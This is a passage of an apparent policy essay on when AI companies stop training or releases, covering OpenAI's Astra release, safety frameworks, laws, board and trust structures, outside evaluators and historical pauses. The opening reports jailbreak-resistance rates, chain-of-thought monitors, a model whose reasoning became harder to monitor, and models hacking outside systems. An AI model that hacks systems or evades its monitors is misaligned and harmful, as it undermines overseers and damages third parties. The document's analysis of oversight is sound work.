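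OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authorization. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the rest. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also added monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and stop suspicious activity.

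OpenAI concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Twenty-seven days after the first warning, on September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than before. One of the main safeguards had therefore become less reliable in the model that most needed it.

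Did the rule hold? The trigger worked well. OpenAI acted when it merely suspected that Astra was Critical, and it delayed a valuable product.

The halt was only partial. Read strictly, the 2025 text required OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra until it had specified its Critical safeguards. But some training and testing continued under tighter controls throughout August, and on August 28 OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI could reply that the duty began only when it confirmed the level on September 1. By then it already considered the safeguards adequate, so on this reading the rule never required it to halt anything.

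OpenAI therefore judged for itself that it had met the rule, using standards it wrote while holding back the model. It doesn't seem to have used the competitor clause or finished rewriting the framework before the release. The framework led OpenAI to spend several weeks on safeguards it might otherwise have skipped. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient, so the episode can't show whether OpenAI would have followed the rule if they had taken a year.

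### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work with the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based their 65 criteria on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

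The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent, because much of what the researchers were looking for was not yet in writing at any company. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management and chose the criteria, so the exact percentages matter less than the gaps. The gap on pausing is hard to dispute, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite by more than two months. But the study graded companies' documents, not their behaviour. A company could have scored badly on pausing and still have stopped a training run the following summer, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

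### What the laws add

Several governments now require companies to have frameworks or encourage them to. The table shows how far each goes.

| Rule | Starts | What it adds | Does it forbid going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The company must follow its published framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company must report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
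| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent auditors check the company every year from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, voluntary | The company must define what risk it will accept | Only if the company finds the risk unacceptable |

California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework included a promise to pause, that promise would be legally binding until the developer removed it.

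This gives lawyers a good reason to keep firm promises out of the document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies relevant parts of its voluntary policy to the law. California's duty to comply probably covers these documents. If so, Anthropic could delete the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

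In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company that pays more than that every hour to rent one cluster of chips.

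Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could have asked OpenAI why some work on Astra continued in August. But auditors mostly check whether a company has followed its own rules, which is hard to do when a rule is as loose as "sufficiently minimize".

The European code comes closest to a stopping rule, because companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must set their criteria in advance and explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. None of the three state laws requires as much, and no US regulator can use them to stop a model whose developer has followed its own policy.

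### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic withdrew the industry's clearest promise to pause in February 2026. Over the next nine months it held back Mythos Preview, stopped part of its reinforcement learning and delayed pretraining its next model, though its new policy required none of these steps. OpenAI also did more than its framework required when it paused training on models other than Astra.

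One explanation is that the dangers became more obvious. In February they were mostly predictions, but by August both companies had seen their models break into other people's computers. Another is that a voluntary pause restricts a company much less than a promised one. Anthropic chose when to begin its November delay and will decide when to end it, whereas the 2023 policy could have stopped the company until it could build a missing safeguard, perhaps for years.

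Neither explanation helps much in predicting what these companies will do next time. In 2023, outsiders could read the conditions under which Anthropic said it would stop, but they had never seen it do so. By the end of 2026, they had seen it stop several times, but could no longer look up the conditions that would require it to.

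## Who has the authority to say no

Few written conditions remain that would force a company to stop, so a halt depends mostly on who can order one. Usually that is the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also given a separate body some power over the chief executive. OpenAI's directors have used that power once, and most of them lost their seats within five days.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

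OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. But it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so they could have gone to court to block the change. They agreed not to in return for several promises:

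- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, though he may attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

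This is probably the strongest formal power to refuse a release at any leading developer, and public officials can enforce the agreement behind it. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run, and most of OpenAI's security incidents in 2026 happened during training or testing. In November 2025 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release. There seems to be no public case of it doing so since.

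Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly supervising themselves. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor she interviewed, argues that Altman selected the current board. Fried also thinks that if the terms made it hard to sell shares to the public, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen them.

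### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more legal power in 2023, when it controlled the for-profit company outright and no investor had a seat. On November 17, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned the same day.

Nobody could legally overrule the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, but Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, supplied its computers and held a license to its technology. The following Monday, Microsoft offered Altman and Greg Brockman their own research lab, which their colleagues could also join. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he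 had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

Investors wanted Altman back too. Employees had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that he would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, joined the new board.

The directors could have refused to give in, but they would have had almost no staff left, while their former employees built the same models at Microsoft. Fried says the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left. He and his co-author, Idan Reiter, compare the board to the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, who tried in 2021 to end its sales through an Israeli licensee. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving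 the licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel.

The episode is weaker evidence about a safety halt than it first appears. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In either case, the board showed employees no evidence of danger and asked them to give up a leader they liked. A committee that held back one model and published its test results would ask much less of them.

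A halt would probably meet more resistance if it lasted long enough to threaten the value of employees' shares. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That is about 16 times its 2023 valuation.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in November 2026. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 introduction to the arrangement, the company wanted a body that would keep humanity's interests in mind during "extreme events" and stay out of ordinary business.

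The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trustees cannot themselves veto such a transfer or order a training run to stop.

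To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The board could then order Amodei to stop, and dismiss him if he refused. These steps are legal but would be slow, and the staff might react as OpenAI's did.

For part of 2026, the directors chosen by the trust were not a majority of the board. One of the four resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties, so for more than four months he and the other two stockholder-elected directors could have prevailed over the trust's directors in most tied votes.

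The share listing of November 2026 changed who elects the other directors.

| Seats on the board | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Holders of common stock | All voting stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent |
| One | Investors holding preferred stock | The same vote, which the founders control |

The founders' majority comes from a single share with no financial value. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, so without such a share the founders could have lost control of the vote. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, the share is voted the way public stockholders vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s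 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The listing therefore moved power from investors to founders and did not change the trust's seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, but neither company can vote its shares on general matters. This makes it equally harder for outside investors to force Anthropic to speed up or to stop.

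It is less clear who can override the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried calls this a kill switch and approves of it, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, it would be weakest when management and staff were united against it, as they were against OpenAI's board in 2023. It would be more useful if the founders disagreed with one another. The trust's governing agreement was still secret in early October, when loops urged Anthropic to publish it.

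The trustees' independence and expertise also matter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. The four remaining trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be able to judge whether executives are honest with them, but they would need someone else to tell them that a model was dangerous.

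Stockholders can also sue if they think the directors have neglected the company's public purpose. In a listed public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million in shares do this, and many investors have that much. But a court will usually accept a decision by directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in it, and members of the public without enough shares can't sue on this ground. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

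### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large US developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, holds about 61 percent of the votes. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI was a public benefit corporation too, but gave up that status in 2024.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes such decisions. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes at its parent company. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get more legal independence from Google for their AI work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

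Concentrated power would make a halt easier if the person who held it wanted one. Mark Zuckerberg could cancel a training run at Meta, and investors who objected couldn't replace him, but nobody else at the company could cancel it over his objection.

### What employees can do

The 2023 episode showed that AI researchers can overturn a decision by their company's leadership if nearly all of them threaten to leave. They have used this power to bring back a chief executive but have not yet used it to stop a model.

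In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signers ask Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than the slowdown described in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signers did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, and they did not threaten to strike or resign.

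Some of the signers have considerable authority, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, one of the seven Anthropic founders who control the special share. Both could argue for a halt from inside their companies. But they signed a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which suggests that people near the top also feel unable to stop on their own. Another signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

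Employees who fail to persuade their managers can resign, but they can then no longer object from inside the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team and continued training models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads AI Futures Project, had resigned a month earlier and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The publicity led OpenAI to drop such promises, which let other former employees speak more freely.

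Employees can also report a danger to the authorities. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

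Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, employees saw the danger in time but lacked the authority to act on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He called on governments to require the same of other developers. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

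| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What each one needs for an agreed scope of work |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own reports |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |
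| Can they stop training or release? | No | No |

Anthropic compares METR's employees to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Karpf thinks the comparison fails, since banks accept these examiners only because the government requires it and imposes large fines on banks that disobey. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

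Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. If the industry's funders matched employees' pay, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were checking. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. That addresses part of his objection, but evaluators could still leave for better-paid jobs.

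The evaluators could still make a halt more likely. Executives who know that METR will see the test results have a reason to act before it publishes them. A director or an attorney general who hears from METR as well as from management is in a better position to object. But this depends on how the companies use their power to redact, and Anthropic redacted METR's October study heavily.

### The White House accord

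On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised a broader system of checks. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

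The accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its own models during training and use, including for signs that they might hack into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

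The committee could be the most useful part, because it would give the auditors' findings to people with formal power over management. But the accord doesn't expressly require that the committee be able to halt training or a release. Its independence would also be hard to guarantee at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the directors.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

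Karpf had objected to this kind of self-regulation 12 days earlier. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He would rather see the government enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause, as Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested.

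The usual answer is that only company heads can now slow AI down, which is nearly right for 2026. Apart from the government's intervention in releases that summer, every known pause at a leading developer was the company's own decision. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Although the government hasn't acted, AI Futures Project thinks it could already make US companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation", for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers for a while. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check that companies had complied, though the group would prefer to have auditors inside the companies as well. The group doesn't explain which existing law would allow such an order, and a company would probably challenge one in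 court.

Karpf's argument is a good reason to move these decisions to a public body. But until a public body takes them over, the argument doesn't justify a chief executive starting to train his next model on schedule if he thinks it needs better safeguards.

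## What happened to stopping points in earlier technologies

AI companies have paused work only a few times, and briefly, so those pauses provide little evidence about how a stop lasts for years. Older technologies have a longer record. The seven cases here involve weapons, warships, an airliner, a spacecraft, laboratory biology and medicines. For each one, it helps to know who could refuse, how strong the rivalry was, what happened, how long any restraint lasted and what ended it.

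### Experts whom others could overrule

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and senators demanded an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed US nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the group.

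Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, and none of them would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and designers could make it even more powerful by adding cheap fuel. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought the US stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate deterrent. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to make the promise only if the Soviet Union did too. They thought a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test.

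The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, records a three-to-two split among the commissioners over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. The majority advised against building it at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly and go ahead if that failed. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, pointed out that a decision to refrain was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The commissioners could only advise Truman, who would make the decision.

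*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the commission's advisers came to be left out of the debate over the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, wrote a critique of the advisers' report. Truman regarded it as confidential advice, so the commission could not send it to the advisers for a response. A congressional committee heard from the military in a closed session and came close to recommending the bomb that same day.

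On January 31, 1950, three officials took a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb to the White House. That morning, the defense secretary had persuaded the other two to delete a clause that deferred any decision on producing the bomb until scientists knew whether it would work, which removed a later chance to refuse. The meeting with Truman lasted less than ten minutes. When David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, began to object, Truman interrupted to say that the public excitement left him no choice.

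Truman's announcement sounded much milder than this. In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950, Truman Library), he directed the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had run a US weapons laboratory, concluded that the advisers had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. He also thought the 1952 test spurred the Soviets on and that its fallout may have helped them.

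An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also argues that debris from the American test may have revealed the key idea of strongly compressing the fuel. It reports that British scientists learned the idea this way from the 1955 Soviet test. Yuli Khariton, who ran the main Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that his scientists had got anything useful from the American debris. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Stalin's government would have built it whatever the Americans did. That makes it doubtful that a US refusal would have prevented a Soviet bomb, but York's argument was mainly that the United States could safely wait.

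The engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had a better chance than Truman's advisers. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because the forecast was for a night well below freezing. Rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold, and the engineers did not want to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

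One NASA manager said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol therefore had a veto, at least for that night. Another NASA manager asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then met privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch, and the other engineers were not given a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

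The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster for the president, concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's managers had first opposed the launch, then recommended it at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Engineers testified that they usually had to show a launch was safe, but this time were asked to prove it was unsafe. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the disagreement.

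Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the poll before a rocket launch, in which one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. NASA could stop a launch, and had called off Challenger's the day before the fatal launch because of a stuck hatch handle and strong crosswinds. But the objection over the seals never reached the people who could have acted on it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed their own rules. Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage easier to accept. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough to fix the problem.

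### Agreements between rivals

Five governments managed to stop building battleships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could barely afford. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year building pause. He also proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, some unfinished, displacing about 1.9 million tons in total.

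The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It eventually allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons. The treaty made a few exceptions, including two new British ships. It did not provide for inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so a large violation would have been difficult to hide.

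The weak point of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a country could have. By 1926 all five signatories were building cruisers of about the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, partly because Britain said it needed 70 to protect its trade. Britain, the United States and Japan finally agreed on limits in London in 1930 and extended the treaty's pause in battleship building to 1936.

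The treaty also redirected some of the work. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Carriers made battleships largely obsolete in the next war, so the five governments had limited battleships while continuing to develop the ships that would replace them.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later. Its naval leaders had come to see the treaty's lower limit for Japan as a humiliation and a danger. In 1937 Japan began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty's main limits had lasted almost 15 years, a good record for an agreement among rivals, but they ended because one country withdrew.

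The pause in nuclear testing was much shorter. In 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to object to tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. None of them had signed a binding agreement to continue the pause. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first.

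On July 10, 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear testing. Andrei Sakharov, one of the scientists, objected in a note, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him at dinner. Testing resumed on September 1, during a crisis over Berlin, ending a 34-month pause. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than 50 devices. The largest had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April.

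The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried again to negotiate a nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis. They still couldn't agree on inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that left underground tests out and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

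That treaty is still in force, and its three original members have never openly violated its ban on atmospheric tests. It ended most fallout but did little to stop weapons development. The United States conducted most of its roughly 800 underground tests after signing. France and China, which didn't sign, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. To win over the US military, President Kennedy also promised a vigorous underground program and laboratories that would be ready to resume atmospheric tests.

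### Stopping while others continue

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped work on a supersonic airliner, even though Europe and the Soviet Union had already flown theirs. Boeing was designing the plane, but the federal government was paying most of the development cost. Supporters warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market. Opponents objected to the cost, sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. The House voted narrowly to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46. The House tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused.

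The rivals continued. The Anglo-French Concorde served passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' own airlines bought it, and 14 aircraft entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. The US stop became easier to accept because the competition was losing money. Congress could not have known this would happen, and some of its members presumably expected the country to lose an industry.

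No American supersonic airliner has ever carried paying passengers. One reason is the ban on civil supersonic flight over US land, which took effect in 1973 and which President Trump ordered regulators to remove in June 2025. Private companies had already begun working on new designs by then, so even this stop may turn out to be a very long delay.

Biologists paused some gene-splicing (recombinant DNA) research without waiting for a legislature. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

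About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with proper containment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside, and the most dangerous ones would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The original moratorium lasted seven months, or almost two years if counted up to the release of the guidelines, and there seems to be no known case of a scientist breaking it.

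The rivalry was strong, though it was mostly over who would publish first. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material. The NIH began to relax its rules two years later, as evidence grew that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole exercise had been a mistake.

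### A refusal that happens every year

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely refuses new drugs. Its power to do so grew partly out of a disaster in 1937, when a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A law passed the next year required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a drug, but a company could still go ahead if the FDA did not act in time.

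Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used this law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the US market from 1960. She repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and required the FDA to approve it before sale, so companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected.

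A company must ask the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. A reader commenting on *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations* argues that medicine is a better comparison for AI than nuclear technology because drug rules cover research as well as the finished product.

Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half on the first attempt and almost three quarters eventually. A refusal therefore often leads to more work rather than permanent rejection, but the company pays for that work and cannot sell the drug in the meantime.

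In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa suggests that regulators keep refusing products worth billions because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good. Nobody holds them responsible for the patients a useful drug would have saved. He thinks the same asymmetry affects the ethics boards that review medical research, and it can make restraint very expensive.

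One example is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that using them against Covid-19 would have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. These figures are very rough, since nobody knows how much time the trials would have saved.

Foreign competition didn't break the drug approval system even during the Covid pandemic. As AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. The FDA has loosened its standards in other ways. In 1992 it began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on preliminary evidence, partly because of pressure from people with AIDS. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug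 aducanumab although almost none of its outside advisers thought the evidence was good enough.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who could refuse | Rivalry | What happened | How long restraint lasted | What undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | The president | Very strong | Truman overruled his scientific advisers | No restraint | Fear of a Soviet bomb, pressure from Congress |
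| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Each government | Very strong | A pause collapsed, then a treaty moved tests underground | 34 months for the pause; the treaty is still in force | A Soviet decision to resume |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Each government | Strong | Battleship building mostly stopped and cruiser building grew | Almost 15 years | Japan's withdrawal |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | Strong at first, then weak | Congress ended the funding | More than 50 years so far | Nothing yet |
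| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists, then their main funder | Moderate | Scientists paused, then worked under rules | Seven months to two years | Safety rules, then evidence of low risk |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's managers and NASA | Weak, but with a tight schedule | Managers reversed the engineers' advice | A few hours | Pressure from a customer |
| Drug approval, since 1938 | The FDA | Strong between companies | Companies must prove their case | Still in force | Some loosening at the edges |

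The duration column can mislead, because long restraint isn't always a success. The biologists' short pause achieved its aim of giving them time to work out safety rules, while the supersonic ban may have stayed in place after the reasons for it no longer applied.

### Which explanations survive

Verification seems to matter most when rivals expect one another to cheat, and even then it only provides a warning. Each side could check on the other under the naval and 1963 treaties, which is a common explanation for lasting restraint. The decision to leave underground tests out of the 1963 treaty shows how much verification mattered to the negotiators. But the ability to detect tests within hours did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking the earlier testing pause. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb without proposing a mutual ban, although the Atomic Energy Commission had told him that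 the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. Hundreds of biologists, meanwhile, kept to a moratorium that almost nobody was checking.

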